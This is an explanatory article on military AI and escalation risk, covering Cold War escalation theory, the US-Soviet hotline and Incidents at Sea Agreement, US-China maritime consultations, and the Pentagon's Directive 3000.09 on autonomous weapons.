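# International norms, military doctrine and escalation thresholds for military AI

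## Military AI, escalation and the ways states restrain it

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is any use of AI by armed forces, from logistics and intelligence to weapons. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, lists uses such as routing supply convoys and predicting when equipment will fail. Most of these cause little controversy, but governments argue over software that helps officers choose what to attack and weapons that select targets on their own. Some of the objections are humanitarian, because a wrong choice can kill civilians, and others are strategic, because a wrong or hasty choice during a standoff between two armed rivals could start a war or turn a small one into a large one. Most of the ideas that officials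 and scholars apply to the strategic problem date from the Cold War and concern nuclear weapons.

### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person who decides. Persi Paoli and colleagues describe an algorithm that helps staff plan an air strike. It picks high-value targets out of battlefield data, then tries out versions of the mission within limits that officers have set on area, time and tolerable collateral damage. It can also combine blast radius with population density and the timing of the attack to advise whether the strike would be lawful, but an officer must still order the strike. According to Garcia's *AI in military decision-making* (2026), armed forces already use many such systems in operations.

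Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action. The American Patriot air-defence battery is an old and familiar example. In automatic mode, it can track an incoming missile, classify it as hostile and launch an interceptor while the crew watches.

Specialists classify these arrangements by the human's role in the "loop" of finding a target, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot fire until a person approves the attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon proceeds by itself while a supervisor watches and can stop it, as with the Patriot in automatic mode. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene after activation, perhaps because the weapon has no radio link or acts too fast. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon covers both supervised and unsupervised weapons. Brookings (2024)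 reproduces this definition in a glossary that US experts compiled for unofficial talks with Chinese counterparts.

The labels describe how a system is built and reveal little about how carefully the person in it thinks. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, recounts experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, who gave some participants in a monitoring task a very reliable but imperfect computer aid. Those participants did worse than people who had no aid. They showed what psychologists call automation bias, missing events that the aid failed to flag and following its advice even when their training and fully accurate indicators contradicted it. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds is formally in the loop, but the result may differ little from that of an autonomous weapon.

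Some definitions of human control specify how good that control must be. The criteria in the Brookings glossary are informed and conscious decisions, enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and a tested weapon in the hands of trained operators. States still disagree about what would make control "meaningful", and even about whether "control" is the right word.

### The escalation ladder and conspicuous limits

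Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. The RAND Corporation study *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008) adds that the increase must cross a threshold that at least one participant considers significant. These thresholds depend on perception and need not match the physical damage. According to the study, the first firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 caused more death and destruction than any later air attack, yet both American and Japanese leaders saw the atomic bombing of Hiroshima as the start of a new phase. One side may also fail to recognise the other's threshold. During NATO's 1995 air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for one air-defence target simply because they suited the job, but Serb leaders saw the first use of cruise missiles as a major escalation.

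The best-known model of escalation is the ladder of Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist. His book *On Escalation* (1965) set out 44 rungs, more than half of which involve some use of nuclear weapons. The Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022) recounts that he grouped the rungs into seven units, ranging from a disagreement among states to nuclear Armageddon. In passages collected by the Hudson Institute, Kahn calls the ladder a convenient list of options and insists that many paths lead from a low-level crisis to all-out war, none of them inevitable. Western strategists returned to the idea after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, according to Prospect's *Imagining Armageddon*.

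*Dangerous Thresholds* objects to the ladder metaphor because "you cannot fall up a ladder". Climbing is deliberate, whereas governments can escalate without meaning to. The rungs also imply an agreed order of severity, but it is unclear whether the first conventional bombardment of a city would seem more or less extreme than the first gas attack on a military target. The study instead suggests the image of people picking their way down a treacherous ravine with total war at the bottom.

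In *Arms and Influence* (1966), excerpted at length in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), the economist Thomas Schelling asked why wars so often stop short of the worst that the combatants could do. He argued that enemies bargain over how to fight as well as over who wins. They can seldom negotiate in words during a war, so each side shows by its actions which limits it will keep as long as the other does. This leaves little room for detail, so the limits that work are simple and conspicuous, such as a river, a national border or complete abstention from some weapon. A complete ban on gas needs no explanation, but if some gas were allowed, each side would have to guess how much the other thought acceptable, where and against whom.

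The non-use of nuclear weapons is the most important example. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) observed that by about 1960 engineers could build nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional bombs, so size alone cannot explain why states treat them as a separate class. The US government tried for a time to abolish the distinction. In 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles called it false and wanted it broken down, and President Eisenhower approved a policy paper that declared nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". But the distinction persisted, and by 1964 the record of non-use had itself become a reason for restraint. That year President Johnson pointed to nineteen years without nuclear use and called any decision to end them a political one of the highest order.

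Such conventions can erode. Opponents of the neutron bomb, a small nuclear weapon that kills by radiation with comparatively little blast, argued that commanders would be tempted to use it where they would never use a larger one, which would blur the "firebreak" between conventional and nuclear war. Kahn, in the Hudson Institute extracts, thought this was the clearest line in war and that two or three nuclear uses would badly weaken it.

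Military AI has no line as plain as that, because autonomy comes in degrees and an outside observer cannot directly see how much of it a system has. Anyone who tries to write thresholds for such systems has to work around this difficulty.

### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds* sorts escalation by how it comes about. In deliberate escalation, a state knowingly crosses a threshold because it expects to gain. Germany did so in 1917, when it turned to unrestricted submarine warfare to cripple the British war economy. Britain fought on, and the United States entered the war far sooner than Germany had anticipated. States usually try to prevent deliberate escalation through deterrence, by convincing an adversary that crossing a threshold will bring punishment or achieve nothing.

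Inadvertent escalation happens when a state acts deliberately but does not realise that it is crossing a line that matters to the other side. In late 1950 United Nations forces drove into North Korea, and Washington dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. Beijing had tried to communicate its intention, but too subtly. Chinese troops entered the war, and two more years of attrition followed. Research in Chinese records suggests that the threshold was the 38th parallel, the pre-war boundary between the two Koreas. Historians had long assumed that China was provoked by the later advance towards the Yalu, the river on its border. Threats do little to prevent this kind of escalation, because the side that escalates does not know it is doing so. It needs to know the other side's thresholds, but governments hesitate to reveal them because doing so may expose their weak points.

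Accidental escalation begins with an event that no one in authority intended. On 24 August 1940 German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, which contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz. Training, reliable equipment and clear rules of engagement (the orders that tell troops when they may fire) make such accidents rarer but do not eliminate them.

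These remedies can conflict. A government that reassures its rival to prevent a misunderstanding may look afraid to fight and invite deliberate escalation. Measures meant to deter may make an accident more likely.

Scholars also disagree about how much accidents and misreadings matter. MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts in history broke out without policymakers' authorisation. The Korean case is compatible with that view, since Mao's government chose to fight, even though the American advance that prompted the choice was a misjudgement. If the sceptics are right, people worried about military AI should focus mainly on how it affects the time and information leaders have when they decide, and less on machines starting a war by themselves.

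### How AI might unsettle or steady a crisis

Strategic stability is a condition in which rivals, above all nuclear ones, have little incentive to strike first or enter an arms race. It depends heavily on second-strike capability, the assurance that enough of a country's nuclear force would survive an attack to retaliate. Horowitz explains that war is still possible under strategic stability, but should come only if someone deliberately chooses it. Those who expect AI to undermine this condition usually give four reasons.

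Speed is the most common concern about escalation. If two adversaries field systems that react to each other in microseconds, a clash could intensify before any commander can intervene. Analysts call this a "flash war", and it figures prominently in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, a think-tank survey of claims about AI and deterrence. Slower systems could put similar pressure on leaders. Garcia warns that in a nuclear crisis, they might feel compelled to authorise a response before they fully understand the situation. A government that expects to lose a conventional war quickly may also adopt riskier nuclear postures, such as launching on warning of an attack or delegating launch authority in advance.

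AI systems also tend to fail in conditions unlike those they were trained on. Persi Paoli and colleagues point out that a system that passed its tests in a desert may not work in snow. Software that has learned nothing about a region where civilians customarily carry weapons may classify them as a threat. War often produces unfamiliar conditions, and a competent enemy will try to create more of them. The problem is especially severe for nuclear early warning because there is no large set of real nuclear attacks to learn from, so developers would have to train the software on simulated ones. Crews that trust a system too much may also fail to catch its errors. According to Horowitz, false confidence in the Patriot missile system's ability to tell friend from foe led to deadly friendly fire in 2003.

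Autonomous systems also make intent harder to judge. When a pilot strays across a border, the rival government can draw on long experience to guess whether the pilot was lost or under orders. The same act by an autonomous aircraft might result from an order, a software fault, a hacker or badly written instructions, so a state whose software has malfunctioned will struggle to convince others that the result was an accident. The Brookings glossary has an entry for an "out of control AI-powered military crisis", in which governments cannot confidently tell which of their own actions will escalate the crisis or whether a rival's were intentional. Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020), in the RAND report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, found that machine decisions could cause inadvertent escalation, partly because they differ from human understanding and partly because countries have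 so little experience with them.

Another argument is that a government may send a machine where it would not risk a crew, and so enter confrontations it would otherwise avoid. The intuition is older than AI. Schelling remarked that a single company of American infantry would count as a greater act of participation in a war than $5 billion worth of fuel, ammunition and spare parts. Authoritarian rulers may find machines especially attractive, because a few loyalists could operate them in place of troops the regime distrusts. But machines could also make escalation less likely, since a downed drone leaves no dead crew to avenge. Of the four arguments, this one depends most on guesses about politics.

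Horowitz also sets out the opposing case. Commanders want weapons that work, and leaders want to keep control over escalation, so both have a motive to keep unreliable software away from critical decisions. Much of the pessimism assumes that militaries will act against these interests. Software might also improve on people, who make lethal mistakes when they are tired, angry or badly trained. If it recognises a missile launch sooner, leaders have more time to think and perhaps discover that the alarm is false. Persi Paoli and colleagues see a comparable benefit in targeting, where better estimates of civilian harm could help commanders choose less destructive tactics. Killing fewer civilians also gives the other side less reason to retaliate.

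Better information can also destabilise a crisis. Knowing sooner whether an attack is under way helps both sides, but knowing where a rival hides its missile submarines and mobile launchers makes a first strike more thinkable and gives the rival a reason to fire before it loses them. Horowitz doubts that AI alone will make such tracking reliable. A mobile launcher keeps moving while the attacker relays its position, and following submarines would take vast numbers of sensors and advances in batteries and electronics. But fear of being tracked could be destabilising even if the tracking works poorly.

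There is no evidence yet to settle the dispute, because militaries have barely begun to put modern AI into nuclear systems. Horowitz suggests that the pessimists and the optimists may each be right at different times. Users tend to trust a new technology too much at first, and this is the most dangerous period. After disappointments they may trust it too little and forgo benefits such as help in spotting a false alarm. With experience, their trust comes to match the technology's performance. Horowitz also expects governments that are confident in their second-strike forces to take fewer risks with AI, while states that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea or even Pakistan, might find automation more tempting.

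### The tools of restraint

A treaty has the most legal force, because it binds the states that join it. Existing treaties already cover some military AI. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, for instance, requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. In the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, some states consider existing law sufficient if armies apply it properly, while others want new rules. Legal force does not guarantee that states will observe a limit, nor does it fully explain why they have observed one. The European belligerents of the Second World War had signed the 1925 Geneva Protocol against chemical warfare, but Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* that this did not explain why they did not use gas against each other. The protocol gave both sides a rule they could keep if they chose, and the threat of retaliation in kind enforced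 it.

A political declaration records what governments say they will do, but it does not legally bind them. The main example for military AI is the US-led Political Declaration of 2023, which sixty countries have endorsed by Horowitz's count. A state that breaks such a promise risks little more than its reputation. Supporters hope that if states repeatedly follow the text, it will become a norm, a shared expectation about how states should behave.

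Doctrine is the set of official principles and directives by which a state's forces plan and fight. Soldiers must follow it, but it creates no obligation to other countries, and the government that issued it can change it alone. Pentagon policy, for example, requires that autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Doctrine and the spending behind it can still be part of a tacit bargain. In the 1960s the Soviet Union officially denied that a war in Europe could remain non-nuclear, yet it paid for conventional forces that would have been useless in a nuclear war. Schelling regarded this investment and NATO's own conventional build-up as real arms control, though neither side acknowledged it as such.

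Confidence-building measures lower the risk that one state will misread another. They usually carry the least legal weight, though governments have written some of them into binding agreements. Horowitz, following Marie-France Desjardins, lists four common types: sharing information, allowing inspections and observers, setting "rules of the road" for military operations, and limiting the readiness or activities of forces. For military AI, Persi Paoli and colleagues propose advance notice of certain exercises with AI-enabled systems and a mechanism for reporting incidents and near misses. Such measures address inadvertent and accidental escalation but offer little protection against a rival that escalates on purpose. A state that explains how it keeps its systems safe may also reveal what they can do, or help an adversary build more reliable weapons. Governments have mostly preferred secrecy,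 which, as Garcia observes, leaves their rivals to assume the worst.

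## Cold War crisis agreements and the argument for steady diplomacy

People who want rivals to negotiate over military AI often start from two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, the hotline agreement of 1963 and the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. Both are confidence-building measures, and neither eliminated any weapons.

### The hotline

The hotline agreement followed years of diplomacy. The Soviet Union proposed safeguards against surprise attack in 1954, and by the summer of 1962 both governments had included better communication between leaders in their draft treaties on general disarmament, but Moscow would not separate this measure from the rest of its programme. According to an official American history printed with the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962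 made the need for better communication clear. That December the United States suggested taking up such measures one at a time if necessary, and negotiators signed the agreement in Geneva on 20 June 1963.

The link between Washington and Moscow used teletype machines, not a red telephone. Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* (2013) recounts that written messages travelled along a 10,000-mile cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Washington wrote in English and Moscow in Russian. Each government gave the other four sets of terminals with a year's spare parts, and handed the coding tapes for its own messages to the other's embassy. Each also promised to keep its end running continuously and to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader. The agreement did not list the situations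 that would justify a message, because American officials had thought such a list neither necessary nor desirable.

During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, the United States used the link to keep Moscow from misreading US fleet movements in the Mediterranean. The link carried messages again during the 1973 war, and the two governments agreed to modernise it in 1971, 1984 and 1988. This record, which comes from one of the parties, shows that leaders turned to the link when their forces were close together, but nobody knows how either war would have gone without it.

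### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

The hotline connected heads of government, but it could do little to prevent collisions at sea. During the 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped each other, pilots flew low over ships, and crews staged mock attacks. Soviet warships collided with the destroyer USS Walker in the Sea of Japan while the Walker was shielding a carrier's flight operations. Washington proposed talks in the spring of 1968. That May, a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making repeated close passes of the carrier USS Essex, killing the bomber's whole crew, according to Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*.

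Moscow did not accept the invitation until November 1970. Redden and Saunders (2012) argue in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* that fear of escalation was probably its main reason for accepting. Earlier clashes in the air had killed more than 200 American airmen by one count, but they involved a few aircraft in known places, and the ground controllers directing them had time to think. At sea, whole fleets now operated side by side. The Soviet exercise Okean put more than 200 vessels to sea in 1970, and a collision among so many ships could draw in others. A Soviet interpreter told the Americans privately that naval leaders worried about young captains who lacked the maturity or skill to handle such encounters far from home. By then both sides were also running similar spying missions, and each could harass the other's. Détente, the easing of tension between the superpowers,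 made a deal politically attractive. The negotiators finished days before President Nixon's visit to Moscow, where the two navies' chiefs signed the agreement on 25 May 1972.

The agreement requires ships to stay well clear of each other and to keep out of the way of formations and of carriers launching aircraft. Ships conducting surveillance may follow the other navy's vessels but must not embarrass or endanger them. Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes, or shine searchlights on the other ship's bridge. Pilots may not perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them. Each side generally gives three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to non-military ships.

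The text contains no minimum distances. The Soviet negotiators wanted them, but the US Navy insisted on general rules of good seamanship, and the Soviets gave way on the understanding that the two sides could return to the issue. Moss, a naval historian writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, found it still unresolved 45 years later. He suggested that fixed distances might now make sense because radar and satellite positioning make them easy to measure. He added that without them, an American captain, who has a duty of self-defence, must guess when a high-speed pass signals hostile intent.

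According to the U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction to its own commanders, the two navies signal each other using the international maritime code and a supplementary table they adopted in 1974. Captains can send these signals by flag, flashing light or radio. Radio messages open with the fixed call signs "U.S. WARSHIP" or "RUSSIAN WARSHIP", and the words "YANKEE VICTOR ONE" indicate that the next group comes from the supplementary table. After a suspected violation, units must report promptly and then send a detailed account within 15 working days, with charts, a record of the signals and preferably video. The navy may raise the matter with the other side's naval attaché, the officer stationed at its embassy, but the instruction stresses that such exchanges are not diplomatic protests. Delegations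 from the two navies review the accumulated files every year, alternating between the two countries.

### What the agreement achieved

The best-known figure, which Pedrozo took from the retired American admiral Eric McVadon, is that incidents had fallen from one hundred a year to forty two years after the agreement entered into force. Nobody disputes that incidents fell, and the US navy secretary, John Lehman, said in 1985 that they were far rarer than in the 1960s and early 1970s. It is harder to establish that the agreement caused the fall. Redden and Saunders describe a marked drop in late 1968 and 1969, before any agreement existed, and a rise again in 1970. The agreement also coincided with détente, which might have reduced incidents anyway.

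The navies' behavior when relations were bad is better evidence. During the 1973 war, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean, and Pedrozo reports no serious incident between them. After the Soviet shoot-down of a Korean airliner in September 1983, Soviet ships harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for wreckage. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016), which draws on interviews with the admirals involved, recounts that the United States protested through the agreed procedure and the harassment stopped. The Americans made adjustments too; Lehman told reporters in 1983 that American pilots had changed how they approached Soviet bombers after complaints at a review.

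In 1980 the head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's IncSea review, according to Winkler (2022) in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*. Soviet troops had just invaded Afghanistan, and the navy had counted six violations in eight days against one of its ships, the USS Harlan County, in the Barents Sea. M. J. Cifrino, a Pentagon legal adviser, objected that Moscow could treat a postponement as a breach and that the review was the place to seek redress for the violations. The US delegation went to Moscow but declined the more lavish entertainment. In 1985 Washington did delay a review by six months, after the killing of an American officer in East Germany.

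The agreement does not apply inside territorial waters, where American and Soviet ships bumped each other in the Black Sea in 1988. A 1989 agreement modelled on it covers encounters on land and in territorial waters, and addresses hazardous interference with command networks. The rules also have not prevented bad behaviour since Russia first attacked Ukraine in 2014. Russian attack aircraft made low passes over the USS Donald Cook in April 2016, and in November 2017 a fighter flew within 50 feet of an American patrol plane. Moss notes gaps of several years between reviews, though the navies met in 2017 and, according to the U.S. Navy (2018), in Moscow the next year.

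### The US-China versions

The United States and China signed a maritime consultation agreement in January 1998, but neither wanted a copy of the 1972 U.S.-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. According to a news summary carried by the U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, the American delegation kept the phrase "incidents at sea" out of the title because it recalled the Cold War, and China had long resisted such a pact for much the same reason. The 1998 agreement provided for confidential yearly meetings but lacked the detailed rules and signalling system of the 1972 one. American officers came to discuss how to keep ships and aircraft apart, while Chinese officers wanted to discuss why American ships were there at all.

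That dispute concerns the exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea up to 200 nautical miles from the coast in which a state controls fishing and minerals. The United States, like most countries, holds that foreign forces may operate there freely. China regards American surveillance in its zone as illegal and threatening. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane about seventy miles off Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for eleven days. Wider military contacts stopped for more than a year, although the maritime forum held a special session in Guam that September. In 2009 Chinese vessels, two of them cargo ships, blocked the American surveillance ship Impeccable and tried to snag the cable it was towing.

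The U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014), signed with China's defence ministry that November, filled much of the gap. It draws on naval signals that 21 Pacific navies had endorsed in April 2014, and under it, as under the 1972 agreement, crews should avoid aiming weapons or fire-control radar at the other side. A supplement on encounters between aircraft followed in September 2015. The Lowy Institute pointed out that several of the memorandum's provisions apply only "if mission permits", which leaves each side room to ignore them.

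China has repeatedly withheld meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. It skipped the one in December 2020, according to The National Interest's *The West Must Brace for More Chinese Naval Aggression*, and the South China Morning Post reports that the talks were suspended from 2022 until April 2024 over American contacts with Taiwan. The Pentagon said that Beijing also declined its request for a call between the defence ministers in February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. The meetings have since become regular again. Officers met in Honolulu in May 2026 and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, when they reviewed how the two forces had applied the 2014 rules over the year, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). The two sides still have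 different agendas. At the talks in April 2025, AP's *US and Chinese military officials hold talks on maritime security* reported, the American side raised unsafe conduct by Chinese forces and the Chinese side raised American reconnaissance near its coast.

In a later article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Winkler gives two reasons why the arrangements with China have worked less well than the 1972 Soviet agreement. First, Soviet and American officers handled complaints in private, and a Soviet admiral once admitted that a pilot had broken the rules and would face punishment. Such an admission is unlikely now that China and the United States each publicise the other's misconduct. Second, the 1972 agreement bound the two governments, whereas the arrangements with China are between defence ministries, and the leadership in Beijing has ordered its ministry to break off contact.

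Redden and Saunders give a more fundamental explanation, which is that the rules at sea were already adequate in 2012 and China sometimes ignored them on purpose. In their view, China hoped the danger of a collision would make American surveillance too risky to continue. They liken this to Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance", in which one side deliberately lets a situation become risky so that the other will back away. Appeals to shared safety have little effect on a government that uses danger in this way. A Chinese officer told American counterparts that China cared about its people's safety but put national security first.

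### The case for talking before a crisis

One argument for sustained diplomacy is that governments need months or years to install a secure link or agree on a table of signals, while a crisis may last only days. The Cuban missile crisis led Washington and Moscow to set up the hotline, but only after the crisis had ended. If AI makes crises even shorter, leaders will have less time to improvise such arrangements.

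Rivals first need shared terms. A captain who receives a signal from the 1974 table knows what it means because both navies agreed on the meaning in advance, but military AI has no equivalent. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, proposes that Washington and Beijing agree on a list of the ways AI systems fail and on what separates an accidental disruption from a deliberate one. His proposals appear in a commentary published with Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, which grew out of unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts. Sisson notes that there is no accepted way to estimate the likelihood of any kind of AI-powered military crisis, so governments that want to address the greatest risks first would have to agree on how to rank them.

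They also need to know whom to call and how far to believe the answer. Before the first review in 1973, the head of the American delegation, Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel, told his team to take no interest in secrets and to accept that the Russians might sometimes be right. When the airline lost his Soviet guests' luggage, he joked that the Americans had not finished searching it, and his Soviet counterpart called him an honest man for the rest of the visit. The anecdote proves little by itself, but these officers' successors had a working channel when the harassment began in 1983.

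Procedures also need practice. American and Chinese warships rehearsed the shared naval signals several times after 2014, but the Lowy Institute found no plans for the two air forces to practise the 2015 rules. After the Honolulu meeting, the Chinese navy said both sides had agreed that good communication helps frontline troops avoid miscalculation, according to The Standard's *Chinese US militaries hold candid talks on air and maritime safety*.

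The last step, maintaining contact when relations deteriorate, is the hardest. If a government cancels meetings to show displeasure, it loses them just when an accident would be most dangerous. Cifrino's advice in 1980 followed this logic. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) follows it too, and urges Washington and Beijing to make talking a habit as they plan an incident line for AI.

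The history only partly supports this argument. The Soviet and American navies kept meeting partly because both already feared escalation and wanted to keep spying safely. Regular meetings helped them act on that shared interest, but it is much less clear that meetings can create one. Redden and Saunders thought in 2012 that China's interests might shift over 10 to 15 years as its navy and overseas trade grew. The return to regular sessions is consistent with that forecast, although the opposing complaints of 2025 suggest that any shift is incomplete.

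### The security dilemma

In the same exchange, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University doubts that procedures can achieve much while the two governments distrust each other. Xiao invokes the security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz described in 1950. States arm for their own safety because no higher authority protects them. Other states cannot be sure of their intentions and arm in response, until all of them are less secure. For example, Washington presents its limits on technology exports as protection for national security, while Beijing sees them as an attempt to hold back China's development.

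Xiao concludes that the two countries must rebuild basic trust, starting with less sensitive subjects such as AI safety practices. Kahl would begin with specific measures despite the distrust. The Cold War cases support Kahl's approach, since Moscow and Washington agreed on rules of conduct while still preparing for war with each other. A captain can understand another navy's signal that it is about to turn without trusting its long-term plans. But a similar disagreement has troubled the maritime talks since 1998, and Beijing may see a programme of only technical procedures as a way of avoiding its main complaint.

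### Verification and secrets

Kahl describes a problem particular to AI, which he calls the "double-distinguishability problem". Arms control works poorly when inspectors cannot separate military from civilian technology, and software such as an offensive cyber tool may sit on both military and civilian networks. Even among plainly military equipment, a drone or satellite that uses AI may look just like one that does not. Inspectors would have to look inside the system to tell the difference, which could expose its weaknesses or give a rival information useful for espionage. Governments may prefer no agreement to one that carries these risks.

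Nuclear missiles were easier to inspect than AI systems are. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No comparable instrument can show how an AI system will behave. Methods for reading the inner workings of neural networks exist, but experts do not yet accept their results as conclusive.

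The Incidents at Sea Agreement avoided this kind of problem by regulating conduct. A crew can see when another ship aims its guns at them, and a camera can record it without revealing how the guns work. A similar rule could forbid drones from passing close over warships, whether a pilot or a program is flying them, and some proposals for autonomous systems start from this precedent. However, conduct rules cannot establish whether software is reliable, and a drone may already have hit something by the time its behaviour reveals a fault.

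Several of Kahl's other suggestions need no inspection. The two militaries could warn each other of exercises with drone swarms and report safety lessons afterwards. They could exchange their principles for testing AI systems without revealing the code, and agree in advance how to communicate when a system does something its operators did not intend. He also wants agreed checks on voice and text messages, so that neither side mistakes AI-generated imitations for official communication in a crisis. Either state could still send a false notice or give a misleading account of an accident, but a state that follows these procedures loses little if its rival ignores them.

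### The fear of helping an enemy

Some critics object to agreements even when compliance is easy to check. Pedrozo, who had advised the Pentagon during the 1998 negotiations, argued that a Soviet-style pact would raise the Chinese navy's prestige and might win it a larger budget. He added that the pact would not cover the coastguard and fishing vessels responsible for most of the harassment, so the United States would accept obligations without getting much relief from it. Part of his case is now outdated. He wrote that China was not a naval equal and had no aircraft carriers, but it has since commissioned three. His point about unregulated vessels still applies, and a similar problem exists with AI, where rules for one class of system may push risky behaviour into another.

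The fear is stronger where restraint would slow a force down. If one force waits for a person to approve each shot and its enemy does not, the cautious side may lose the engagement. A slow negotiation might also set limits on technology that both sides have already replaced.

Defenders reply that the Cold War measures required very few concessions. The 1972 agreement did not limit fleet sizes or weapons, and it let both navies continue their surveillance at lower risk. Modest agreements have also lasted. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces expired in February 2026, but Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Miscalculation*, judge that narrow agreements to give notice of missile launches have been durable and successful.

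This reply applies better to notices, signals and hotlines than to Kahl's most ambitious proposal, that both countries pledge to have a person positively authorise any use of weapons in routine peacetime encounters. Limiting the pledge to peacetime reduces the military disadvantage, since crews shadowing a ship or intercepting an aircraft usually have no reason to fire. But neither side could see whether a person was making the decision aboard the other's vessel. A government that took the pledge would have to rely on its own commanders to keep it and accept that the rival's commanders might not.

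## National doctrine: the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons and its counterparts

A government can order limits on how its own forces use AI without a rival's consent. The most detailed public example is Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, American forces may develop and use lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports of a ban. The directive sets conditions on how they do so.

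### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense's current policy, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". Analysts at the Congressional Research Service (2026) take the phrase to mean broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then choose and attack targets without a human in the loop.

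The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets an operator has selected. If an officer selects a particular formation of enemy tanks and fires missiles that home in on it, the missiles are semi-autonomous, even if software tracks the tanks and decides when to fire. If the officer sends the same missiles to look for any tank of a certain model, they are autonomous, because a type of target does not count as a "specific target group". The classification depends on who selects the target, so a weapon with very sophisticated software can still be semi-autonomous.

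The directive does not cover mines, unarmed vehicles or cyber tools. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems. The directive also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, so it appears not to cover software that only recommends targets, such as the decision-support systems American forces used in the 2026 war with Iran.

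The testing rules apply to every weapon the directive covers, however the department buys it. Testers must check that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who is trying to defeat it, although no test can reproduce everything an enemy might try. They must also look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. The weapon should finish its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it should stop or request more input from an operator. Testing continues after the first operational trials. Engineers who change the software must show that they have not weakened critical safety features, and the service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that require new tests.

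The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still achieves its mission. It does not require the lowest possible risk or give a number for what is acceptable. Operators must be able to see what the weapon is doing and know how to switch it on and off. This should help a supervisor notice a fault, but the supervisor may still lack time to think or succumb to automation bias.

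### Senior review, exemptions and the waiver

Autonomous weapons outside a few exempt categories also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The first reviewers are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer. For the second review, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group of policy officials, lawyers, testers and military staff advises them. Fielding means any operational use outside tests, exercises and experiments, so the rule also covers a prototype that the department sends to a war zone.

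At the development stage, the reviewers verify that the design allows for human judgment, limits attacks in time and area, accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and keeps failures unlikely. They also check the test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they need evidence that the training and controls work, a completed legal review, and a demonstration that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it does not behave as intended. Neither list covers the weapon's effect on a crisis. The under secretary for policy could ask how a rival might interpret the weapon's actions, but no criterion requires anyone to answer.

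Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. Supervised autonomous weapons that protect bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attack are also exempt if they fire only at equipment, as the Patriot does when it shoots at missiles in automatic mode. So are those that defend deployed drones, under the same condition. The last exemption covers non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming. An autonomous weapon designed to select and attack people therefore needs the review unless someone waives it. Programme officials who claim an exemption must document it.

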